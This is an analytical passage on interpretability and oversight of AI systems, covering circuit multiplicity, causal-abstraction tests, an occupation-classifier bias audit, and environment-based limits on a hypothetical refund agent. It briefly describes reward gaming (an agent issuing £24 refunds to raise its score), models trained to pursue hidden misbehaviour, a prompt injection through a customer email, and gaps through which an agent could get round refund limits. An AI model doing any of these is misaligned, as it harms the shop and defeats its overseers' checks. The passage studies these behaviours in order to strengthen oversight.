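In the first, they looked for circuits and then for meanings. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such labellings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

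In the second, they started from an algorithm and searched for its place in the network. They applied the swap test to every possible placement of two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each formula. By the field's strictest standard, the same network therefore implemented two different algorithms.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

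One reply is that these networks had far more capacity than they needed, while a large model has to pack many skills into the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a network on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell, though only up to about four gates. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

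Later work suggests that the problem persists in larger language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports competing circuits in the open Pythia models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion weights. It doesn't settle whether circuits made of learned features, instead of the network's own components, would reduce the problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) covers three model families and reports that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less so when its confidence was high. This complicates oversight, because people are most likely to want explanations of low-confidence answers.

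Some of this multiplicity is harmless. An abstraction hierarchy allows many-to-many links, so if several circuits do the same job, it should list them all as means to one end, and an overseer benefits from knowing about the backups. In the circuit for the Ann and Ben sentences, Wang and colleagues found backup components that take over if a researcher disables the main ones. Multiplicity is a serious problem when the same parts support two incompatible accounts of what their job is.

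Méloux and colleagues consider whether even that matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let people predict and control the system, so two that do this equally well are equally good. An overseer could accept this while the two explanations agree. A network's parts don't wear out, but an input unlike anything in training may disrupt one part and not another, and developers alter parts when they retrain. In either case, the two hierarchies would lead the overseer to different conclusions, as they did with the lamp.

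Disagreement between analysts also matters when an explanation serves as evidence. The full title of *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) states that circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic variation", and the paper measures the consequences when someone files an explanation for the record. A provider that used a circuit diagram to show that it had met its Article 14 duties could be challenged by an equally careful analyst with a different diagram.

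### A translation that fits anything

The map τ is a weak point of the swap test. Because a feature can be spread across many neurons, researchers first transform the activations so that each variable has its own place. They usually search by computer for the transformation that makes the swaps succeed. Most researchers allow only linear transformations, in effect rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed that restriction and proved that any algorithm then passes as an abstraction of any network. The proof makes five assumptions:

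- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer confuses two different inputs.
- At every layer, some activation can produce any given output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in their proper order.
- The network performs the task.

Roughly, the result holds because an unlimited transformation can do the computing itself. If a layer retains all the information about the input, the transformation can recover the input, work out the value of the algorithm's variable, and pick an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The account then passes the test, but this gives no information about how the network works.

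Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights, of which only the two largest had learned the Ann and Ben task. With a powerful non-linear transformation, the Ann and Ben algorithm matched models of every size, including those that could not do the task. It matched perfectly even when the weights still had their random values from before training. Random weights do not implement an algorithm for finding Ann, so the perfect match must have come from the transformation.

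This probably does not discredit causal abstraction, because researchers can make the test harder. When Sutter and colleagues tested the transformation on names they had not used to fit it, the match largely disappeared. Anyone who claims to have found a function inside a model should therefore have to show that it holds on new material. Restricting the test to linear transformations also makes it harder to pass. In the largest of these models, the linear match became nearly perfect only after full training, roughly in step with the model's performance.

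The restriction to linear transformations is justified only if networks store their variables linearly. The evidence that they do is encouraging but incomplete. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such storage in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but admit they cannot justify it formally. Linear transformations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes some that connect unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

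The Spanish and French swaps are less open to this objection because Gurnee and colleagues computed the directions from the model's average responses and did not tune them to make the swaps work. But their method misses anything not linked to words the model could say. Even so, a published middle-level function from that work deserves more confidence than one from a search that could have fitted random numbers.

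### Whose purpose goes at the top

The discussion so far has taken the top of the hierarchy, the model's purpose, for granted because the people who commission a model know what they want it for. But knowing the intended use doesn't establish what training produced. The intended use also differs from the training objective. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text, but people rarely buy one for that purpose.

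A model can also score well in training for the wrong reason. Suppose the road authority trains its scheduler on past decisions and intends it to minimise the number of damaged cars. In the earlier example, the ring road had both more traffic and more damaged cars than the rural road, so "repair the road with the most damage" and "repair the busiest road" both send the crew to the ring road. If every training case is like this, the two rules earn the same score, and nothing in the score favours the one the authority intended. Then a hard winter breaks up the rural road, which now damages 1 in 10 of its 500 vehicles, or 50 a day, against 20 on the ring road. A scheduler that learned the first rule sends the crew to the rural road, while one that learned the second still sends it to the ring road.

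Langosco and colleagues produced an example of this in 2022 with a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Nobody had intended this, and it had not shown up in the training score.

Physiology has a similar problem. An appetite for sugar was good for the body when sugar was scarce but is bad for it now, so "nourish the body" is an imperfect account of what the appetite does. Physiologists therefore use the purpose as a standard for judging the parts and find out separately what each part responds to.

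The same treatment suits a trained model. The intended purpose can go at the top of the hierarchy if readers take it as the standard by which the overseer judges the outputs, and not as a sign that the parts below exist to serve it. That inference is safe in a plant, where an engineer chose each pump to serve the purpose, but in a trained model it is a hypothesis that needs testing. The training objective doesn't belong at the top, because it explains how the model came about and is no use as a goal to the overseer of a finished model.

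Researchers may be able to read a model's learned purpose from its internals. Gurnee and colleagues tried their lens on two models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. One catered to known biases in the system that scores models during training, and the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" on prompts where its visible behaviour looked unremarkable. These are useful leads, although the researchers in such a test know that there is something to find.

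Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough. Misbehaviour that training had made routine might bypass the J-space, as the Spanish prose did. Nanda expects the lens to help auditors think of hypotheses, but it will produce many false positives and may miss important things.

### Building from parts that people understand

If much of the middle of a large model's abstraction hierarchy stays blank, analysts can describe something else, such as the analysis around the model, as they have for an occupation classifier, or engineers can build the system differently. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one comprehensive AI system with many small agents whose purpose and workings people can easily grasp. The idea and the name "interpretable primitives" come from Wahde and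 Virgolin. In this design, people set the strategy and priorities and decide which primitives to use, and the primitives do the work.

The example is railway traffic control during a disruption. The analyst interviews controllers or observes them at work, breaks the work down into goals, tasks and subtasks, and rates each subtask as a candidate. The criteria are whether its purpose is clear, whether people can follow how it gets from its inputs to its result, and whether it is a self-contained action that combines well with others. "Select the best rerouting strategy" fails because it bundles several actions and trade-offs. "Identify the trains affected by the disruption at this place in this period" does much better because it has named inputs and a rule that anyone can state, which is to list each train whose planned route crosses the blocked section during that period.

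With such components, the hierarchy has no gap between the purpose of the railway and the individual agent. Keeping trains moving requires finding the affected ones, and a particular component does that. The component may still be a neural network, since Dettling and colleagues ask only that people can follow the process, not that they understand the mechanism. But the unexplained part is now small and bounded. A controller who doubts the list of affected trains can check it against the timetable, but can't check "the best strategy" that way.

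Errors also become easier to locate. Suppose a plan uses ten components, each right 99 times in 100, and their errors are independent. All ten are right in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of plans. A single large model might do better, but in the other 10 per cent of plans a controller can check the ten results and find the wrong one.

However, a person must again choose the rerouting strategy, which may be the difficult judgement the railway wanted a machine to make. Ten components also form 45 pairs that might interact badly. Dettling and colleagues recognise this risk, and their criteria count hidden side effects and excessive mental load against a candidate. They have not yet built or evaluated a system with their method.

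They derive the components from a task analysis, so the components reflect what controllers do in situations that somebody described. A disruption that nobody described could require a component that doesn't exist. Starting from a work domain analysis of the railway might reduce this risk, because the analyst would ask which functions the tracks, trains and signals could support before asking which ones people had been observed using.

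The road authority could apply the same idea to its language-model agent. Engineers would write a fixed program that calls a language model for narrow jobs, such as extracting the depth of each pothole from an inspection report, instead of letting the agent choose its own steps. The system could no longer improvise, but the engineer who confirms the schedule could trace it from the potholes to the dates. The model would stay within these jobs only as far as the software enforced the limits, for example by letting it return nothing but a number. A model that also received all the authority's passwords could still close a lane.

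## A hierarchy of the analysis around a model: the occupation classifier

An analyst who can't fill in the middle of a model's hierarchy can still describe how people check the model. Obolonkova (2025) did this for a program that classifies short biographies by occupation, in *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, a master's thesis from Auckland University of Technology. B. L. William Wong supervised the thesis. Paudyal and Wong (2018) had earlier proposed an abstraction hierarchy, in *Algorithmic opacity*, as a way to make algorithms transparent to criminal intelligence analysts.

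The classifier is built on BERT, a neural language model much older and smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots. Obolonkova trained it on 10,000 biographies and tested it on another 10,000. Each biography was labelled with one of 28 occupations and a gender, recorded only as male or female. The model got 81 per cent of the occupations right.

The risk with such a classifier is gender bias. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, found that the gap between how often a model recognises men's and women's occupations tends to follow the gender imbalance in each occupation. Some bias remained after they removed names and pronouns from the texts. Obolonkova's model shows the same pattern for surgeons. Her test set contained 311 male and 47 female surgeons, and the model recognised 75 per cent of the men and 55 per cent of the women.

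### From head counts to transparency

Her hierarchy has a branch for fairness and a branch for explainability, which meet at the top.

| Level | Fairness branch | Explainability branch |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Transparency of the AI system | Transparency of the AI system |
| Values and priority measures | Fairness | Explainability |
| Purpose-related functions | Assuring balance between groups, assessing parity | Reasoning, meaning that a person can trace a decision |
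| Object-related processes | Comparing numbers and accuracy for men and women | Importance check, contrastivity calculation |
| Physical objects | Biographies, occupation and gender labels, counts | Words in a biography and what each contributed |

The levels are not strict, since a later chapter calls the balance and parity checks lower-level functions, but the means-ends links still work. Someone who wants to know whether the model is fair can go down to the parity assessment, then to the accuracy for men and for women, and finally to the labels and counts behind those figures. Going up the levels shows why the analysis counts female surgeons, which is to find out whether the model treats them fairly.

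The hierarchy describes an audit carried out by engineers, software and a specialist in human resources, and none of its functions belongs to BERT. The model would assign the same occupations if nobody ran a parity check, whereas a juice plant that stopped heating its juice would produce something different. Obolonkova's conclusion lists attention weights, which are part of the network's inner workings, among the things her framework connects to higher functions. But her calculations use only the texts, the labels, the model's outputs and the contribution of each word to an output, so the network itself remains opaque.

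The purpose placed at the top of the hierarchy also affects which problems an overseer finds. A recruitment platform would use a classifier to match people with jobs, but this hierarchy has transparency at the top. The test set contained 45 paralegals, and the model recognised none of them. Because men and women both scored zero, there is no gap between them and the class passes the parity check. A hierarchy with "assign the right occupation" at the top would have led an overseer directly to this failure.

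### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The explainability branch depends on SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed from game theory. It gives every input feature, here every word, a share of one particular prediction. The shares φ₁ to φ_M and a base value φ₀, which is the average prediction when no words are known, add up to the model's output:

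output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M.

Suppose a biography has only two informative words, "surgery" and "hospital". With both hidden, the model gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.1. With "surgery" alone it gives 0.5, with "hospital" alone 0.2, and with both 0.9. "Surgery" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.55, as its share. The share of "hospital" is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.25. The base value of 0.1 plus the two shares equals 0.9, the probability with both words visible. With more words, SHAP averages over every possible order, though in practice the software estimates the result from a sample.

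Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among the input features has three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the proof applies only after someone has fixed a rule for what the model would output with some features absent, and the choice of rule affects the shares. For text, one tool might delete a hidden word and another might replace it with a blank.

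One of Obolonkova's examples is the biography of a development economist, which the model correctly labelled "professor". The word "Professor" contributed 0.13, far more than any other, and the two uses of "economics" contributed about 0.05 each. A full stop, a comma and "of" each contributed more than "Chicago". An overseer learns from this that the model relied heavily on the job title, which happened to be in the text. It is unclear why a full stop should count towards "professor".

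### A ratio that isn't 1 at balance

To sum up each explanation in a single number, Obolonkova proposes a measure that she calls explanation contrastivity. Let *P* be the sum of the positive contributions, which push towards the predicted occupation, and *N* the sum of the negative ones with the minus sign dropped. Then

contrastivity = *P* / (1 + *N*) if *P* is larger, and *N* / (1 + *P*) otherwise.

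She adds the 1 to avoid dividing by zero. She writes that a value of 1 means "perfect balance" between the two sums and that values near zero mean the greatest imbalance. On the same page, she calls values between 0.8 and 1 "highly contrastive", which she takes to mean that the explanation clearly separates the predicted occupation from the others. These two readings conflict, because an explanation can hardly be both evenly balanced and clearly in favour of one answer. The table compares her formula with the smaller sum divided by the larger, which does match her description of balance.

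| *P* | *N* | Her formula | Smaller sum ÷ larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 1.85 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.07 |

Perfect balance gives 0.33 in the first row, and it can never give 1 because *P* / (1 + *P*) is always below 1. The last row is well above 1, which is possible only if SHAP is explaining a raw score with no upper limit. If the output is a probability, *P* − *N* is the output minus the base value, which can't exceed 1, so the formula can't exceed 1 either. Obolonkova's published values suggest that she was explaining probabilities.

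In that case the measure mostly reflects the model's confidence. When *N* is close to zero, the formula reduces to *P*, which is then roughly the output minus the base value. The second row could come from a base value of 0.05 and an output of 0.90. The third row has the same base value and output, but its words count much more heavily both for and against the answer. This raises its contrastivity, so the explanation looks more decisive even though it contains more evidence against the answer.

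It is also unclear whether Obolonkova's ratio is contrastive. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) uses the term in its ordinary sense, for an explanation of why the AI recommends one thing rather than a plausible alternative, such as nurse rather than physician. Obolonkova's ratio treats everything that counts against the predicted occupation as the alternative, so a recruiter can't tell which of the other 27 occupations came close.

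### Which gaps it found

Obolonkova tested whether contrastivity could reveal unfairness. For each occupation, she used a t-test to compare average contrastivity for men and women. She treated a difference as significant if *p*, the chance of seeing one at least that large when the true averages are equal, was below 0.05. The difference was significant for six occupations: model, nurse, pastor, physician, rapper and teacher. She then compared these results with gaps in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of an occupation's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that occupation. The table shows the eight occupations she lists as having an accuracy gap, plus physician.

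| Occupation | Women | Men | F1, women | F1, men | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 44 | 88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| Dietitian | 97 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| DJ | 5 | 30 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Model (the job) | 166 | 36 | 0.83 | 0.53 | −7.05 | below 0.001 |
| Pastor | 19 | 57 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 2.11 | 0.04 |
| Rapper | 6 | 31 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 3.27 | 0.004 |
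| Surgeon | 47 | 311 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.75 | 0.09 |
| Teacher | 261 | 164 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 3.74 | below 0.001 |
| Physician | 531 | 532 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.001 |

Obolonkova claims that the measure correctly identified 66.7 per cent of the classes with accuracy bias. In this table it identified four of the eight, or 50 per cent. She doesn't show her calculation, but four of the six occupations that the test flagged, or 66.7 per cent, had a listed gap. If the figure comes from there, it is the share of flags that were correct rather than the share of biased classes that were found.

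The largest gap, for dietitians, was not statistically significant. Obolonkova reasonably attributes this to small numbers, since the test set had six male dietitians and five female DJs. She suggests a 10 per cent threshold for accountants and surgeons, but only the gap for surgeons would be significant at that level. With 28 tests at the 5 per cent level, one or two would be significant on average even if there were no real differences.

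She treats the flag on physicians as a false alarm because the accuracy gap was only 3 per cent. Her results table shows a gap of 8 points, which exceeds the 7-point threshold she later adopts for a meaningful difference. By that threshold, twelve occupations have a gap, and the test flagged six of them and no others. This result is more favourable to the measure than the one she reports, though she chose the threshold to suit this model.

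The signs of *t* are a bigger problem. If lower contrastivity marks the group that the classifier serves badly, *t* should have one sign where women have the lower F1 score and the opposite sign where men do. Women have the higher score among models, rappers and teachers, but *t* is negative for models and positive for the other two. Men have the higher score among pastors, and *t* is also positive. Whichever average she subtracted from the other, as long as she did it consistently, two of the four successful detections point to the wrong group. So the measure may detect a difference between men and women, but an overseer couldn't rely on it to find out who is worse off.

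### The Risk Mapper

The display that Obolonkova built from the hierarchy is a scatterplot with one point for each occupation. She adapted it from the Risk Map, which Wong and Gulden (2017) proposed in *Risk map as a library management information dashboard* to help library managers locate problems. The horizontal axis is the ratio of men to women in the data, with 1 at the centre. The vertical axis is the gap between their F1 scores. Dashed lines mark the acceptable range, so a balanced occupation with equal accuracy lies inside the lines and the surgeons lie well outside. Colour and shape show whether an occupation has uneven numbers, uneven accuracy or both, and a bold border marks a significant difference in contrastivity.

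A second screen, for single predictions, shows the biography with the influential words in bold, a vertical scale from red to green for contrastivity, and a small copy of the scatterplot that keeps the occupation in view.

The scatterplot shows two related figures together, and a viewer can pick out the worst cases without reading a table. Obolonkova first defines the vertical measure as one group's accuracy divided by the other's, which would show which group the model does worse on, but she plots only the size of the gap. Accountants and teachers therefore appear at almost the same height, although the model does worse on women in the first case and on men in the second. The label "Favors men" on the horizontal axis refers to the numbers of men and women in each occupation, so rappers fall at that end even though the model was more accurate for women.

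To catch the small classes, she added a rule that flags occupations whose contrastivity difference isn't significant but whose F1 gap is at least 7 points. The rule also has a condition on the ratio of men to women, but the condition's alternatives cover every possible ratio, so it never excludes anything. In effect, the rule finds accuracy gaps by measuring them directly, which is sensible but doesn't need contrastivity.

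No user tested either screen. Obolonkova checked the design against the proximity compatibility principle, a guideline from display research that people combine pieces of information more easily when they are close together. She lists user experiments as future work. The thesis therefore has no evidence that an overseer with the Risk Mapper would catch more errors than one with the same figures in a spreadsheet.

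The nearest evidence comes from a study of the same task with a different display. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed people an AI's suggested occupations for short biographies, with explanations based on features of the text. The explanations changed how fair people thought the AI was, which affected how often they followed it, but did not help them tell good suggestions from bad ones. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, and these overrides were no more accurate than the others. This result counts against the second screen, which also highlights words. It has less bearing on the scatterplot, which shows a pattern across hundreds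 of surgeons that a reader of one biography can't see.

### What an overseer still gains

The audit hierarchy helps an overseer get from a broad worry to something they can act on. An overseer who suspects unfairness can find the surgeons on the scatterplot, see that the data contain few women among them, and read the biographies that the model got wrong. The remedy might be to collect more biographies of female surgeons, or to have a person review every biography that could be a surgeon's. The overseer can do all this without knowing what happens between BERT's first layer and its last. The hierarchy would also still apply if the model were retrained or replaced, since only the numbers would change, whereas an account built on circuits might have to be redone.

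The hierarchy gives much less help with surprises. Equal numbers and equal accuracy for men and women, which Obolonkova calls invariants, are targets. In the water tank, a mismatch between the flows and the level means that something is broken, but a ratio of men to women other than 1 may not. The test set had 247 male dentists and 135 female ones, yet the model's F1 scores were 0.92 for the men and 0.93 for the women. SHAP does supply a true invariant, because the shares always add up to the output, but they do so for wrong answers as well as right ones.

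Most of the display also depends on knowing the right answers. Obolonkova could compute F1 scores because her biographies were already labelled with occupations. A recruitment platform that already knew everyone's occupation would not need the classifier, so its overseer could draw the scatterplot only for a hand-labelled sample. Contrastivity is the exception because it needs only the model's output and the text, so it would be valuable for monitoring a system in use if it worked. Obolonkova did not test whether it finds more errors than the model's confidence alone, which requires no extra computation.

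## Modelling the task environment instead of the agent

Obolonkova's hierarchy let an overseer check a classifier without examining its internals, but mostly where someone already knew the right answers. Another option is to describe the classifier's task environment, meaning the part of the world an AI system acts on: its data, tools, permissions and rules, and the people it affects. The road engineer did this on a small scale by checking a schedule against traffic and damage counts. An analyst can describe the environment without waiting for interpretability researchers to succeed. The usual argument for starting there uses the example of an ant and is decades older than language models.

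### The ant on the beach

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is a jagged line that is hard to describe, and someone who saw only the drawing might take it for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing upwind between islands.

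Simon explains that the ant knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it, so its path is complicated because the beach is. Another small creature with the same home might well take a very similar route. Simon asked how differently an ant-sized machine would behave if it had similar senses and a few rules, such as "when faced with a steep slope, try climbing it obliquely".

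He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, which can be tested by crediting the ant with a few simple properties and seeing whether they account for what it does on this beach and on similar ones. The ant need not be simple, since its cells are very complicated but may have little to do with the route it takes. The argument is attractive for opaque AI because a system nobody can read on the inside might still behave in ways that its surroundings explain.

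Simon went on to make the same claim about human thinking. Vicente used the ant to justify the order of the phases in cognitive work analysis. If much of what operators do reflects the plant, an analyst who starts with the operators' thoughts will credit them with complexity that belongs to the plant, so it is better to describe the plant first and the operators' mental abilities last. *The Heuristic Version of Cognitive Work Analysis* (2019), a study of medical emergencies, adds a route in the opposite direction, starting from particular situations and tracing how people adapt to the constraints of the domain. An analyst could do the same with an agent's logs.

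### What the argument assumes about an agent

Simon attached conditions to his claim. People's behaviour reflects their surroundings to the extent that they adapt effectively, and only in the light of their goals. He also chose to count memory as part of the surroundings. An analyst who applies the argument to an AI agent therefore relies on these premises:

1. The agent has a goal, and the analyst knows what it is.
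2. The agent adapts to its surroundings well enough for them to shape what it does.
3. Whatever the agent has in memory counts as part of its surroundings.
4. The analyst can describe the surroundings, and the agent stays inside them.

Training can give an agent a different goal from the one in its instructions, as with the scheduler that sent crews to the busiest road. Text that the agent reads can also redirect it, whereas nothing an ant meets on the beach can change where it lives. For example, if a customer's email claims that the manager has approved a full refund, a language model may treat the claim as an instruction.

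Language-model agents adapt to their environment, usually rewriting a query and trying again when a database rejects it. But they also do things that their environment doesn't explain, such as citing a returns policy that the shop never had. Simon expected behaviour to show an actor's inner limits where adaptation ran out. The environment is therefore a better guide to an agent that is working well than to one that isn't, which is the kind an overseer mostly needs to know about.

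The exception is an agent that adapts too well. Suppose a shop scores its agent on customer satisfaction and lets it issue refunds below £25 without approval. The agent can raise its score by giving refunds of £24. An analyst could predict this from the shop's rules and scoring, without knowing anything about the model.

Simon treats memory as part of the surroundings, which causes more trouble for language models. An agent's notes, its files and the conversation so far fit this idea, because an analyst can read them. But a language model stores most of what it knows in its weights. If the weights count as surroundings, the surroundings can still explain behaviour, but the analyst then has to describe the opaque part, and the blank middle levels come back. It seems better to count only the stores that people can read and accept an incomplete explanation.

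How well an analyst can describe an agent's environment depends on the agent's tools. A refund system is small enough to describe in full, but the open web isn't, and an agent may also act on things outside the analyst's model.

So the ant argument is a shaky basis for predicting what a language-model agent will do. An overseer can use a description of the environment for the more modest task of checking whether a proposed action breaks a limit. That check doesn't depend on the agent's goal, memory or ability to adapt, but it does require a correct limit and accurate records.

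### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, and either pays refunds or proposes them to a member of staff. The shop and its figures are invented. This is a hierarchy of the shop's refund work, with the agent left out.

| Level | Entries for refunds |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Customers get back what the shop owes them; the shop obeys consumer law and stays in business |
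| Values and priority measures | Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid; few unjustified refunds; short waits |
| Purpose-related functions | Establishing the grounds, working out the amount, paying, keeping records |
| Object-related processes | Payment software returns money; the database stores orders; the carrier's system tracks parcels; email carries messages and photographs |
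| Physical objects | Orders, payment records, tracking records, messages, the written policy |

The useful invariant is at the second level. For every order,

amount paid = amount refunded so far + amount still refundable.

A customer paid £80 for two lamps and has had £50 back for one of them, so the shop can refund at most £30 more. The agent now proposes a refund of £45, which is £15 over that limit and would bring the total refunded to £95 on an £80 order. The overseer can see that this is wrong without knowing anything about the agent, and it would be just as wrong if a new member of staff had proposed it.

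As with the leaking tank, the overseer can see the error only in the relation between the numbers, and can't see its cause there. The agent may have overlooked the earlier refund, or the records may be wrong. If the shop had refunded £25 once and a clerk had entered it twice, £55 would remain and a refund of £45 would be within the limit. The overseer has to follow the links down to the payment records to find out which.

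The limit also lets the shop calculate a worst case. If the limit holds, the agent can't overpay this customer by more than £30, whatever goes on inside the model. With 1,000 open orders and an average of £30 still refundable on each, the most the agent could pay out is £30,000. A daily cap would reduce the most it could pay out in a day to £2,000. Interpretability researchers can't yet calculate such a maximum from the model's weights.

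### Enforced limits and written rules

Whether the limit holds depends on how the shop imposes it. The payment software might refuse any refund larger than the amount remaining, in which case the £45 payment fails. Or the agent's instructions might tell it not to exceed that amount. If the agent doesn't follow that instruction, the payment goes through unless someone is watching and stops it.

Rasmussen's distinction between causal and intentional constraints doesn't separate a limit enforced by software from one written in an instruction, because people chose both. But software can make a limit almost as hard to break as a physical barrier, while an instruction depends more on the agent complying. An analyst who describes an agent's environment should therefore record what enforces each constraint.

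| Constraint | What holds it in place | What happens if the agent goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above the amount remaining | The payment software | The payment fails |
| A person approves refunds above £100 | Software that pauses the payment | The payment waits |
| Refunds only for faulty, late or returned goods | A sentence in the agent's instructions | The money goes out, and only a later review would find the mistake |
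| Consumer law | Courts and regulators | A customer may complain months later |

Even an enforced limit may have gaps, because the software that enforces it checks only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the agent can also issue vouchers through a different tool. It could refund £30 to the customer's card and add a £15 voucher, and the payment software would not detect the excess. Timing can also create a gap. If the agent sends two requests for £30 at the same moment, badly written software may check both against the £30 remaining before it records either, and the customer then has £110 back on an £80 order. A hierarchy helps the analyst find such gaps because they can start from the balance and list everything below it that can move money.

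But enforcing every rule in software would be a mistake. If one of the lamps scorched the customer's carpet, the shop might reasonably owe more than the price of the lamps. Software that rejects every payment above the balance would block an honest settlement. Written rules leave room for such cases, so an analyst has to be careful about which limits to treat as absolute.

### A false claim for £20

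The agent now proposes refunding £20 on the grounds that the second lamp arrived with a broken shade, although it arrived undamaged. Since £20 is less than £30, the payment breaks no limit, and the accounts balance whether the customer lied or the agent misread the message. Checking the total would reveal a leak from a water tank, but it would not reveal that a refund was paid on false grounds, because the records still account for all the money.

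The analyst can add relations that connect claims with evidence. For example, a claim that a lamp arrived broken conflicts with a carrier record that still lists the parcel as in transit, and a refund for returned goods needs a record that the goods came back. Each new relation moves some errors outside the bounds, where the overseer can see them. But the records don't cover everything, and if the lamp has arrived and the photograph shows a broken shade, nothing in the shop's systems shows who broke it.

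Good limits also change the mix of errors that reach a person. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a week, of which 20 exceed the limit and 40 are within it but unjustified. The limit catches 20 of the 60 errors. If the shop then gives the agent a tool that calculates the remaining amount correctly, the limit catches nothing, because the only errors left are the 40 that look fine. An overseer who reviewed 50 of the 1,000 refunds at random would see about two of these errors, and would have to recognise them as wrong.

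Extra information about the AI's decision may not help with that. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tested several kinds of explanation for AI credit decisions. It calculated that it needed 8,860 participants in four groups to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Explanations that the regulator calls data-centric helped participants challenge errors in the algorithm's logic, such as leaving out a relevant fact about the consumer. But they made participants worse at spotting incorrect input data, and a false claim about a lamp is an error of that kind. The FCA suggests that the extra material may give people more to search through, or that they may take it as confirmation.

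### Lending money with an AI assistant

Someone who knows lamps and couriers might do better than someone who knows only what the agent wrote. Dikmen and Burns (2022) tested a version of this idea in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*. Burns also co-wrote the trading study. They used a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which private individuals lend money directly to other people and lose some of it if the borrower doesn't repay. Non-expert participants chose investments with the help of an AI assistant, and some also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified.

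The participants with domain knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and said they trusted it less. Their overall investing performance was no better.

Dikmen's (2022) doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, supervised by Burns, describes the method behind this kind of support. Dikmen used work domain analysis to find domain knowledge missing from existing explanations of AI decisions, then added it. An online credit approval study with 100 participants found some improvement in how people saw the AI, and signs that context mattered.

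The thesis then reports a lending experiment with 60 participants. Some saw the domain knowledge on a separate display, some used an AI assistant with the knowledge built in, and the rest had no access to it. As in the article, participants with domain knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong. In the thesis, they also performed better, and the knowledge had a limited effect on their perceptions of the AI, whereas the article reports less trust and no change in investing performance.

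The thesis and the article appear to report the same lending experiment, but their performance results differ. This may be because they defined performance differently, since judging more loans correctly need not lead to higher returns in a short simulation. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the finding on reliance is safer to use.

People can rely less on bad advice and still do no better. Suppose an assistant makes recommendations on 20 loans, getting 15 right and 5 wrong, and an investor accepts or rejects each one.

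| | Good advice followed (of 15) | Bad advice rejected (of 5) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without domain knowledge | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| With domain knowledge | 12 | 3 | 15 |

These numbers are made up, and Dikmen and Burns do not report that people rejected more good advice. But lower trust could have this effect, and an overseer who catches two more errors while blocking two more good decisions makes no more correct decisions overall. Whether that is still a gain depends on what each mistake costs. If a bad loan loses £500 and a missed good one forgoes £50, the second investor is clearly better off.

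*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), another lending study, also found that reliance changed while decision performance stayed similar. In its pilot, some participants saw predicted outcomes as an explanation of the AI's recommendations. This increased over-reliance, mainly because people became more willing to follow advice not to lend when the predicted outcome was negative. In every condition, including the one with no explanation, participants followed correct recommendations significantly more often than incorrect ones, so they could already tell the two apart to some extent from the case itself.

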